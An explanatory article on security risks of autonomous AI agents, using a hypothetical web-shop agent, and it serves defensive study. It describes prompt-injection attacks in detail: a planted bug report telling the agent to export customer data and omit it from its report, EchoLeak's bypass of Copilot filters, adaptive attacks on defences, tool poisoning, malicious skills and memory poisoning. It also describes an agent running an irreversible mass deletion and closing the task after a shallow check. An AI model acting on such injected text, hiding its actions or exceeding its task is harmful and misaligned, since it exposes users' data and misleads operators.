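# How AI systems that act autonomously change software security, threat modelling and accountability

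## What changes when software acts instead of advising

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop and uses tools to take actions towards a goal. The model is usually a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own, the model can only advise. It drafts an email or a piece of code, and a person decides what to do with the draft. Once developers connect the model to tools, other software carries out what the model writes, and the email is sent or the code runs. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, makes the same distinction between generative AI, which makes content for people to use or act on, and agentic systems, which can plan and act without a person in between.

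A web shop with 50,000 customer accounts might use a maintenance agent that reads customers' bug reports, edits the code repository (which holds the program's source code and its change history), queries the customer database, and can deploy fixes to the live shop. The shop's developers could already do all of this, but now a model's output is enough to trigger any of these actions.

### The agent loop

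A language model cannot run anything itself, so the ordinary software around it, called the harness, feeds it text, runs its tool calls and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the shop's agent would go through much the same one.

Say a customer reports that she gets every order confirmation twice, and the agent's task is to find the cause and fix it. The harness first builds the context, which is all the text the model receives when it chooses its next step: standing instructions, a description of each available tool, some details of the machine the agent works on, the task, and the customer's report. The model then writes either a closing message, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something, such as run a query on the customer table. The harness runs the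 query with the credentials the shop has given it, adds the request and the result to the context, and sends the whole context back to the model. The result shows that the customer has two accounts under one email address. The model writes another tool call, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call in it.

In Bolin's small example, a user asks for a diagram in a project's README file, the model's first tool call prints that file, and the file's text becomes part of the next prompt. But a single turn can contain hundreds of calls. When the context gets too long for the model, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items that represents it, so a late step in a long task relies on a condensed account of the earlier ones.

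Everything the tools return is added to the same text as the agent's instructions, so a stranger's bug report can appear beside instructions from the shop itself. The agent's closing message is a poor guide to what happened. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has written or edited on the user's machine. By the time a developer reads "I fixed the duplicate emails", the agent has already made the change.

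### The security vocabulary

Most of the terms that security engineers use for such a system are older than agents and carry over with small adjustments.

A principal is the person or organisation on whose authority an action happens. For the maintenance agent, that is the shop, even when a customer's words prompt the agent to act. Engineers also use the word for any identity that a computer system can authenticate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use this second sense when they recommend building each agent as a "distinct principal" with its own cryptographic keys.

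Least privilege is the rule that an account or program gets only the permissions its task needs. The agencies illustrate the risk of ignoring this rule with an agent that installs software patches and has write access to every file. An insider outside the privileged IT group tells it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs and nothing in the system checks whether the insider has the authority to request that.

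A trust boundary is a point where data or authority passes between parties that are trusted differently. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on building software by describing it to an AI system in plain language. It counts five trust boundaries around a coding agent: with the human, with the model, with the tools, between the local machine and the cloud, and with external packages and plug-ins. One task can cross several, and material that an attacker has corrupted at one boundary travels on to the next, where the receiving component trusts it again. In the shop, a bug report passes from an anonymous customer into the context, and the model's output based on it then passes into the database.

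A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can influence it. The bug-report form was part of it before the agent was added, but a malicious report could then do little more than mislead a developer. Now the form feeds a program that can change the database, so an attacker may try prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it so that the model follows it as an instruction.

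A threat model is a structured account of what can go wrong in a system, who or what could cause it, and what the owners do about it. The adversary used to be an outsider, a dishonest employee or a compromised supplier. Jha and colleagues add the agent itself to their list of adversaries, including when nobody has manipulated it and its own decisions are simply unreliable. The agent belongs in the threat model because it can also take significant actions that neither an attacker nor its operator directed.

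### Four levels of autonomy

How much any of this matters depends on how far the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, lets the agent go without a person. Jha and colleagues distinguish six levels, from the autocomplete that finishes a line of code to an agent that starts maintenance tasks on its own. In their scheme a level depends on how much the agent may do unasked and on which decisions still need a person's consent. Four are enough to follow the security argument:

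| Level | What the agent does | What a person does | In the web shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Suggests | Writes text or code | Reads it and decides whether to use it | A database command appears in a chat window |
| 2. Acts after approval | Runs each step once a person agrees | Approves or refuses every step | The agent displays the command and waits |
| 3. Acts alone | Runs its steps without asking | May watch the session and interrupt | The command runs, then the next one |
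| 4. Acts alone, outcome reviewed | Completes the whole task unattended | Looks at the finished result | A developer finds a closed bug report and a new version of the shop |

Jha and colleagues identify two thresholds on their own scale. The first is where an agent begins to execute actions as well as propose them (between levels 1 and 2 here), so a flaw can affect a developer's machine or a build server, the computer that assembles and tests the software. The second is where the person reviews only the result (between levels 3 and 4), so a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone has checked the agent's work. They also insist that the levels describe how an agent is used. The same product can be used at level 2 on one person's computer and at level 4 in the cloud, so a claim that an agent is safe or unsafe is incomplete unless it specifies the level.

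Agents are now common, especially in software work. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40 percent said they were scaling agents in one or more business functions, up from 27 percent the year before. Among smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22 percent. The figures are self-reported, and "scaling" can mean many things.

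Traces in code are stronger evidence. For *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues searched projects on GitHub, the largest public host of source code, for the configuration files and signed changes that coding agents leave behind. They found these traces in roughly 72 to 76 percent of 12,794 projects created after late August 2025, compared with 26 to 33 percent of 127,670 older ones. The sample leaves out projects with fewer than ten stars (GitHub's bookmarks), and many of the new projects are tools for AI agents, so the percentage would probably be lower for, say, the internal code of banks.

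Neither figure measures autonomy. The best source on that is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyses the use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and of the interface through which other firms build on its models. New users let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and by their 750th session the share was above 40 percent. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls from the other firms' systems, 73 percent appeared to have a human involved in some way and 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Both percentages are rough, because Anthropic's own model classified the calls with only a partial view of the systems around them. The riskier actions in the sample included deploying bug fixes to live web applications, which is the shop agent's job.

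### One wrong command, at two levels

Back in the shop, the model has found two accounts for one customer and takes it that the database needs a general clean-up. The right command would keep the newest account for each email address and delete the others. The model writes this:

`DELETE FROM customers WHERE id NOT IN (SELECT MAX(id) FROM customers GROUP BY last_name);`

The last word of the command should be `email`. As written, the command groups accounts by surname and keeps only one for each, so if the 50,000 accounts share 9,000 surnames, it removes 41,000 accounts.

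At level 1 the line appears in a chat window and nothing else happens. The developer who reads it has several chances to catch the error. She may find `last_name` odd, count the affected rows first, or try the command on a copy of the database. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that many failures of a standalone model end at the generated output unless a person or another component acts on it. If the developer pastes the line in unread, the shop loses the same 41,000 accounts, but only after someone with authority over the database has chosen to run the command.

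At level 3 the same characters go to the harness as a tool call. The harness passes them to the database, which confirms that the agent's account may delete rows from that table. Neither checks whether surname was the right column. The database deletes the rows, and the harness adds the database's reply, including the number of deleted rows, to the context. The model might notice that number, but it might just as well test its fix by checking whether the customer who complained still has two accounts. She doesn't, so that test would pass, and the agent would close the bug report and move on to the next one, leaving the customer table ruined.

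Baek and colleagues describe a loop in which a bad decision changes something outside the model and the changed state feeds later decisions. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the shift from advising to acting as a move from "thinking wrong" to "acting wrong". A hallucination (a false statement that a model produces as if it were true) is misinformation in a system that only reasons, but it becomes a faulty operation in one that can execute actions, even if the model is no worse.

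The size of the damage depended on the agent's permissions as well as its autonomy. If the shop had given the agent an account that could only read the table, the database would have refused the command, and the loop would have continued with an error message in the context. Jha and colleagues accordingly treat an agent's authority and its autonomy as separate dimensions of risk.

### What security practice relied on

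The shop may also have an ordinary clean-up script that a developer wrote years ago and that runs every night unsupervised. Nobody worries about it, so acting alone cannot be the whole difference.

The script's code paths are fixed, so a reviewer can read every operation it could perform, in every possible order, before it first runs. A reviewer can't do this for an agent, because the model chooses each step as it goes; the surname command did not exist until moments before it ran. The set of tools does stay fixed. This limits the agent tightly if each tool does one narrow thing, such as looking up an account by email address, but hardly at all if one of them runs arbitrary commands.

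The script also keeps code apart from data. If a customer enters a database command as her surname, a properly written script stores it as text. Programmers have often got this wrong, but the remedy is well known and the database itself enforces it. Jha and colleagues write that in an agent's context, the developer's intent, retrieved material and tool output form one sequence with "no enforced separation between instructions and data". Codex attaches a role to each item to indicate how much weight it should have, but the model still has to apply that weighting, which is much weaker protection than an enforced separation.

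The script also does the same thing each time it processes the same table, so a test today helps predict what it will do tomorrow. But the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can take different actions in response to identical prompts.

A model that only advises also lacks these three properties, but a person reads its output and decides what to do. Security practice relied on that human decision as a fourth safeguard. For the script, the developer who wrote it and the colleague who reviewed it decided in advance what it would do. The deployer of an agent chooses whether to keep a person in this role. Choosing level 3 or 4 removes that person, and with them the check that made up for the three missing properties.

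The evidence for Level 2 is poor, although it looks like the obvious compromise. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of the permission prompts they see. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the rate alone is little evidence that users miss dangerous ones. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. They stopped it 13.6 percent of the time. The rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts. An automated classifier, which checks each tool call and blocks those it rates as risky, stopped 89 percent of the same commands. Since August 2026, new sessions on most of Claude Code's individual and team plans have used that classifier by default instead of asking the user for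 approval.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and testers working on someone else's practice project have less to lose than developers working with their own database. The fall over the course of a session is harder to attribute to either factor. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes, but only 3 percent of its individual permission requests, which suggests that they still exercise judgement when the question is worth reading.

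People can also control an agent by watching it and interrupting. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users, even though they approved fewer actions by hand. The company interprets this as a sign of active monitoring and argues that oversight means being in a position to step in when it matters. That seems right for a long code refactoring, but interrupting is much less useful against a deletion that takes a second. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

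## How text from outsiders becomes an agent's action

If a web shop's agent follows an instruction in a bug report, a stranger has used the shop's tools without logging in. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attacker puts the instruction in a bug report, an email, a web page or a code comment, where an agent may read it while working for someone else. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction to the model.

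Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) distinguishes prompt injection, a term he helped to popularise, from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to ignore its developer's restrictions. He argues that programmers who confuse the two tend to dismiss injection as an embarrassment for the model company, although their own users lose data.

### From a bug report to a tool call

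An agent has to read bug reports to fix bugs, so its operator can't keep outside text out of the context. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions more weight, but Willison argues that models can't reliably rank instructions by where they came from. If the model acts on an outsider's text, it writes an ordinary tool call, which the harness runs with the agent's credentials. Nothing in the call shows whether the operator or an outsider prompted it.

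Suppose an attacker reports that a shop's order page displays the wrong delivery address. After a believable description of the bug, the attacker adds a paragraph in the style of the shop's own developer notes. It gives instructions for reproducing address bugs, which are to export every customer's name, email and delivery address to `address-check.json` in the site's public folder, deploy, and mention only the address fix in the closing message.

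The model takes this for the shop's procedure and writes a command that exports the three columns. The database confirms that the agent's account may read the customer table, and the file appears in the repository. The model writes a second call to deploy the change, and the deployment system confirms that the agent may deploy. The attacker already knows the file name, so he types it after the shop's web address and downloads the details of 50,000 customers. The developer reads in the closing message that the agent has looked into an address problem. Nobody stole a password, and each component did what its programmers intended.

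An attacker can insert text months before an agent acts on it. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, describes a recurring gap between the two events. The attacker's paragraph could sit in an old, unanswered report until the shop tells the agent to clear the backlog. Attackers can also plant such text in a tool's description or in the notes an agent keeps between sessions.

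### The confused deputy

The pattern is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the systems architect Norm Hardy told what he called a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, let users name a file to receive its debugging output. The operators had also given the compiler permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. One day a user named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

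Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the operators, and no way to keep them apart. His colleagues first added a command that let the compiler choose which authority to use, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. He came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but he couldn't direct it to the billing file because he would have no capability for that file.

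Much of this applies to the maintenance agent. It holds the shop's authority while it works on text from someone who has almost none, and the database checks the agent's permissions, not the stranger's. Hardy also observed that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the operators widened its permissions. Similarly, an agent that reads bug reports is harmless until somebody connects it to the customer table.

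The comparison fails because the shop's attacker controls more than Tymshare's user did. The user supplied a file name, which the compiler put to one fixed use, whereas the attacker supplies free text, from which the model may take the operation as well as the target. Hardy's remedy also assumes a deputy that knows for whom it is acting. The compiler's programmers knew that the statistics were the operators' business and the debugging output the user's, but had no way to express it. An agent can state whose request it is carrying out, but the injected paragraph corrupts that judgement. Capabilities would still reduce what the agent can reach, but if the job needs both the customer table and the deployment system, the agent must have access to both, and a stranger's text can make it use them together.

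### Three conditions for data theft

According to Willison, data theft becomes a danger when an agent can reach private data, reads content that an attacker might control, and can send information out. An attacker needs all three, so removing any one is enough to prevent the theft.

| Condition | In the web shop | A remedy that removes it | What the shop gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | The customer table | The agent works on a copy filled with invented customers | Some bugs appear only with real records |
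| Untrusted content | Bug reports from the public | An employee reads each report and writes the agent's task in her own words | Nobody can leave the agent alone with incoming reports |
| Outward channel | Deployment to a public website | A person checks and releases every deployment, and the agent's machine has no other route out | Fixes wait for a reviewer, who has to notice the extra file |

The third condition, a way to send data out, is the easiest to overlook. Willison notes that any tool that makes a web request can carry stolen data, including one that loads an image or offers a link for a user to click. The shop's attacker needed no means of communication beyond the agent's ability to deploy a fix, which few people would count as one. Willison lists fourteen cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and others, and reports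 that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route out. That doesn't help people who connect tools from several suppliers themselves, because no single vendor sees the whole combination.

The test covers only data theft. An agent that cannot send data out can still follow a stranger's instructions to delete the customer table or add a backdoor to the shop's code, and preventing that depends on how far the deployer limits the agent's permissions.

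### EchoLeak

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email and files. Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, had a working version in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. The attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, the system could retrieve that email along with internal documents. Hidden instructions in the email made the model put sensitive details from its context into a web address in its answer.

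Microsoft had several safeguards against this, and the researchers got past each of them. A classifier looked for injection attempts, so they phrased the email as an ordinary request to its human recipient. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed links written in a less common format, with the address on a separate line at the end. A link works only if someone clicks it, so the researchers used an image, which the employee's program fetches automatically. The browser accepted images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address on request, so the stolen data left through Microsoft's server. The email also told Copilot not to mention the email, and the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

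Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, and the public advisory followed on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers.

EchoLeak was new in that it could take data from Copilot without the user clicking a link. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production AI system, but *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, found in February 2024 and fixed that July. A phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide the results in a link, which the user had to click. Both cases came from researchers, and neither shows how often criminals use the method.

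Copilot couldn't send email, but it could leak data by displaying an answer. In a related 2025 case, ShadowLeak, hidden text in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research tool send data from the user's inbox to an attacker's web address. The request carrying the data came from ChatGPT's own servers, so, as *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes, an employer monitoring its staff's browsers and computers might not have seen it.

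### How often the attacks work

The largest public test of indirect prompt injection is a competition run by the security company Gray Swan with government AI institutes from the UK and the US and several model developers, many of which had their own models among the targets. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models from 2025. Participants controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a code comment, and could see the conversation so far and the exact action they had to trigger. To win, they had to make the agent take the harmful action and, in most scenarios, keep any sign of it out of its final reply.

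Participants succeeded 8,648 times. Their success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded in 2.5 percent of attempts on coding agents and 4.8 percent of attempts on agents using other tools. One template, which told the model it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Real attackers usually know less than these participants did, so Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn.

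Newer models resist the old attacks better. When the organisers replayed a selection of successful attacks, 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites a Google safety report in which under 1 percent of attacks carried over from the arena succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The organisers had given the developers the attack data for their own models, so part of this improvement may come from familiarity with known attacks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has held five further rounds, the latest in August 2026.

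Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a new test with 100 scenarios, in which an attacker uses injected text to try to control an AI assistant. In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to book a tutoring session, and the injected text has to make it record a particular set of blood-pressure and heart-rate readings. The attacker consists of sixteen AI agents that share notes and their best attempts, with up to 320 tries per scenario. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, resisted every attempt in 87 scenarios over the first 150 tries and in 66 over all 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 34 scenarios over the first 150 tries and in 10 over all 320. Three leading models whose weights anyone can download, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted all 320 tries in one scenario.

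These results are worse than a deployed product would give, because the researchers turned off Google's defences outside the model and chose harmless target actions, which a model's training to refuse harm wouldn't block. Testing harmless actions seems fair for the shop, where exporting some addresses to a test file doesn't look harmful either.

Other tests fall in between. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) measured injections in synthetic compliance documents and found an average success rate of 10.7 percent against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8 percent against the older GPT-4o, and over 83 percent against three small open models. Sonnet 5 ignored every blunt command to override its instructions, and attempts to extract data worked 2 percent of the time, so other kinds of injection must have succeeded much more often than the average. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 40 tasks, classed 19.6 percent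 of attack runs as compromised when a language model judged them and 15.4 percent under simpler automatic checks. The agents openly refused in at most 1 percent of runs, so a failed attack usually left no refusal to alert the deployer.

Gray Swan's 0.5 percent is the success rate per attempt, while Gemini 4 Argon's 34 percent is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 320 attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a rate of about 0.13 percent per attempt would produce that 34 percent.

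### What a low rate is worth

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance that all *k* fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Success per try | After 10 tries | After 100 tries | After 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

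If each malicious bug report has a 1 percent chance of working, an attacker who can file a hundred has a 63 percent chance that at least one works. One is enough, because the export takes all 50,000 records at once.

The formula assumes that *p* stays constant, and the competition offers some support for this. Successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. But *p* varies between scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or some 320 each if they were evenly spread. At 0.5 percent per try, the formula predicts at least one successful attack in around 80 percent of scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 13, or 35 percent. The formula therefore overstates the risk for a randomly chosen scenario, while the average rate understates it for the 13 where attacks succeeded. A shop owner can't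 tell from the published average which group her setup belongs to.

### Filters, training and attackers who adapt

Developers try to lower *p* by changing the prompt, filtering the model's input, or training the model to ignore injected instructions. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against injection and jailbreaking. The original tests had found attack success near zero for most of these defences, but had largely replayed fixed lists of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead used programs and people to attack each system, revising their attempts based on how it responded. These attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

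One defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task, and another marks off the trusted text with special delimiters. Fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1 percent of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained on examples of prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2 percent with fixed attacks to 96 percent with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks also beat three of the four filters more than 90 percent of the time, and the fourth 71 percent of the time.

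The defence MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If both runs produce the same tool calls, the outside text must have caused them. Attackers who knew the design added a line telling the model to ignore the injected instructions if it was only summarising the text, so that the second run would not repeat the tool calls. With this change, 95 percent of their attacks succeeded.

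Many of the successful texts don't look like attacks. One was worded as a company policy requiring staff to log a calendar change by deleting a certain temporary file. A filter strict enough to block that sentence would also block a lot of ordinary office email. The shop's false developer note also presents the harmful step as part of the job.

Nasr and colleagues tested against a strong attacker, who had ample computing power and, in tests of filters, could see the filter's confidence score. The shop's attacker gets far less feedback, since he can see only whether his file appears on the website. But if the shop uses a widely available model, he can build a similar agent and refine his text on that instead. Text that works on one model may also work on another. In Gray Swan's replays, the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 percent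 of the time.

Developers have since changed how they train models against injection. Nasr and colleagues had argued that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise, and that the training process has to keep generating new ones. OpenAI did this when it trained GPT-5.6 using GPT-Red, an attacking model that learns by playing against defending models as they train. *GPT-Red* (Wallace and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attacker reliably breaks OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5 and finds more successful attacks than human testers. OpenAI itself describes GPT-5.6 as its most robust model to date.

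Google's results show that better models resist attacks better, but only up to a point. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, Gemini 3.6 Flash withstood 150 attempts in 3 of 100 scenarios, and Argon did so in 87. When the attackers were weaker models that couldn't see Argon's reasoning, Argon held out in more than 96 percent of scenarios. A robustness score therefore depends partly on the attacker the testers had available, and it becomes outdated as better attackers appear.

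Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should combine trained resistance with other layers of defence, and Nasr and colleagues grant that filters stop unsophisticated attackers. Adding a filter that catches nine attacks in ten to a model that resists 99 percent of them cuts the success rate per try from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, so an attacker needs about 700 tries for an even chance of success, up from about 70. This holds only if the two layers fail independently. The attackers in Nasr and colleagues' study searched for text that would both pass the filter and get the model to follow it, and they also got past several filters in combination.

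Willison is "deeply suspicious" of products that promise to catch 95 percent of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. He's right if attackers can keep trying without consequence. If each failed try leaves a trace, the filter is much more useful, because the shop's attacker would have to send about twenty reports for each one that got through, and the other nineteen would be evidence for anyone who looked. How well such safeguards work in practice is still poorly documented. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 claims in the literature that a particular safeguard works against a particular attack, but only 278 of those claims rested on a direct test of the pair.

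## Tools, memory, add-ons and other agents as ways in

The bug-report form is the most obvious way into the shop's agent, but the harness also adds tool descriptions, instructions from add-ons, notes from earlier sessions and messages from other agents to the context. An attacker who can change any of these can steer the agent without filing a bug report. A flaw in the harness's code can be worse, because it may give an attacker control no matter how well the model behaves.

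How long the damage lasts depends on what the attacker corrupts. A corrupted search result normally affects only the task in which the agent reads it. A false note in the agent's memory can affect every later task until someone deletes it. If a corrupted agent infects other agents, the damage can continue after the first agent's owner has cleaned it up.

| Part | What normally passes through it | How long corruption lasts | Seen outside laboratories? |
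|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Descriptions of each tool, and the data it returns | One task for a result; as long as the tool stays connected for a description | Yes, researchers have found malicious tool servers in public circulation |
| Add-ons | Instructions and scripts for a kind of job | Until someone removes the add-on and anything it installed | Yes, in large numbers |
| Memory | Notes from earlier sessions | Until someone deletes the note | Yes, for covert advertising; harmful actions only in tests |
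| Other agents | Tasks and results | Possibly after the first agent is clean | Researchers' demonstrations on real systems; self-spreading attacks only on test systems |
| Harness code | Everything above | Until the user installs a fix | Hundreds of published flaws, which are not evidence of attacks |

### Tool descriptions and results

Many harnesses get their tool descriptions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools, which Anthropic introduced in late 2024. As *MCPTox* (2025) explains, the harness connects to one or more MCP servers, programs that offer tools and carry out the calls to them. Each server sends the name and a plain-language description of each of its tools, and the harness puts these in the context.

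If the shop connects its agent to a courier's server to look up parcels, the courier writes the description of the parcel tool. Whoever controls that server can add an instruction to the description, an attack that security researchers call tool poisoning. The instruction is in the agent's context from the start, so it could affect what the agent does with the customer database even if the agent never looks up a parcel.

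*MCPTox* tested poisoned tool descriptions using real tools from 45 MCP servers. The attack succeeded more than 72 percent of the time against the most susceptible agent, and every model refused less than 3 percent of the time. These tests date from August 2025, and newer models resist injected text better, so the risk is probably lower with today's leading models.

A better model won't help when the weakness is in the connection itself. *MCPSecBench* (2025) tested 17 types of attack on three platforms. Those aimed at the protocol, such as intercepting the traffic between harness and server, succeeded every time under controlled conditions. The protocol's largest revision, released on 28 July 2026, builds in OAuth, a common standard for granting access without sharing a password. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the revision leaves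 more of the enforcement to the developers who connect the tools. Kale builds such systems, but his article is an opinion piece, and the 2025 results don't show which attacks still work on the new version.

Reviewing a tool before connecting it helps less than it would with ordinary software. Truong-Le and colleagues describe "rug-pull" attacks, in which a tool behaves well during inspection and changes after deployment. A shop that uses a courier's tool might not notice the change, because the code runs on the courier's computers. Ox Security examined 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 67 percent of the MCP servers ran on infrastructure that their publishers controlled, so nobody outside could check the code. Among the malicious servers, 82 percent were malicious in the first version Ox saw.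 Rug pulls were therefore the less common case, but comparing a malicious server with its earlier versions would usually reveal nothing. Ox sells security products, and its figures depend on its own criteria for flagging a component.

A legitimate tool can also be a way in if it has a flaw. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes a server that lets an agent control a web browser. Injected text can make the agent use it to start any program on the machine, and the harness treats this harmful call as part of the user's permission to browse the web. The maintainers archived the server in May 2025 and will not fix it. Coding agents still install it and similar abandoned packages, which together have had more than 17.3 million downloads since July 2025. Nobody has yet seen an attacker use the flaw.

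### Add-ons from public registries

A skill is an add-on made mostly of text. *SkillScreen* (2026) describes the usual format as a name, a note on when to use the skill, and instructions that may include commands or code. A skill describes how to use the capabilities an agent already has, whereas an MCP server adds a new one. The shop's developers might install a skill for tidying a customer database, and the agent would then follow a stranger's instructions using the shop's credentials.

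The best-documented case of malicious add-ons is ClawHavoc, from February 2026. OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is its public marketplace for add-ons, called skills. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could upload one. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026), the security company Koi audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones. They posed as tools such as cryptocurrency wallets and YouTube utilities, and 335 of them listed a fake prerequisite for the user to install. On a Mac, this led to Atomic Stealer, a program that collects passwords and other private data and is sold to criminals for $500 to $1,000 a month. Some of the others hid a backdoor in working code or sent the agent's own credentials to an outside address.

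Attackers have long tricked people into installing fake prerequisites, but an agent can now carry out the installation, so a person may never see the suspicious step. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* describes skills on ClawHub that looked clean themselves but contained instructions for the agent to download and run something else. One account had published more than 300 of them.

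ClawHub responded by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, check every new skill and rescan active ones daily, but this was not enough. *MalSkills* (2026) searched seven registries and confirmed 400 malicious skills, 262 of them in three registries, including ClawHub, that already ran or claimed to run security checks. Nearly 90 percent of the 400 stole data or sent it out.

The share of skills that are malicious varies widely between registries. In Koi's audit, 12 percent were malicious. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined 25,187 skills from another registry, skills.rest, and marked 814 as suspicious, but confirmed only 21 (less than 0.1 percent of the total) as malicious from their behaviour. A single campaign can account for most of the malicious skills in a registry, so neither percentage is a good estimate for other registries.

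Scanners fail most clearly when the harmful part of a skill is added after the scan. In June 2026 the security firm AIR built a harmless fake skill as a demonstration. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that it got past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's own count, reached 26,000 agents. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, explains that the skill told agents to fetch further instructions from a web address. The scanners checked the skill's text correctly, but AIR changed the instructions at that address after the reviews.

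Criminals have used a similar delay. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes August 2026 findings by Zenity Labs that attackers copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these copies had 1.7 million downloads, though a download does not necessarily mean a victim, and one machine can download a skill many times.

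Deleting a malicious skill may not end the attack. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) confirmed 131 malicious skills, some of which installed additional hidden skills to preserve the attacker's access. Another sent the agent's financial queries through an attacker-controlled server, and the user would have received normal-looking answers while the skill was installed.

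### Stored memory

An agent's context disappears at the end of a session, so many harnesses also keep a long-term memory. The agent saves notes there, and the harness puts relevant ones into the context of later sessions. The shop's agent might note that address bugs usually come from the checkout page, which would save it time on the next address bug.

Memory poisoning means getting a false or harmful note into this store. Suppose the agent in the last section had not exported customer data straight away, but had saved the "procedure" in the false developer note as a useful fact. If an honest customer then reported another address bug, the harness would supply the attacker's instruction as one of the agent's own notes, even if the original report had been deleted. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), agents retrieve such entries without checking where they came from.

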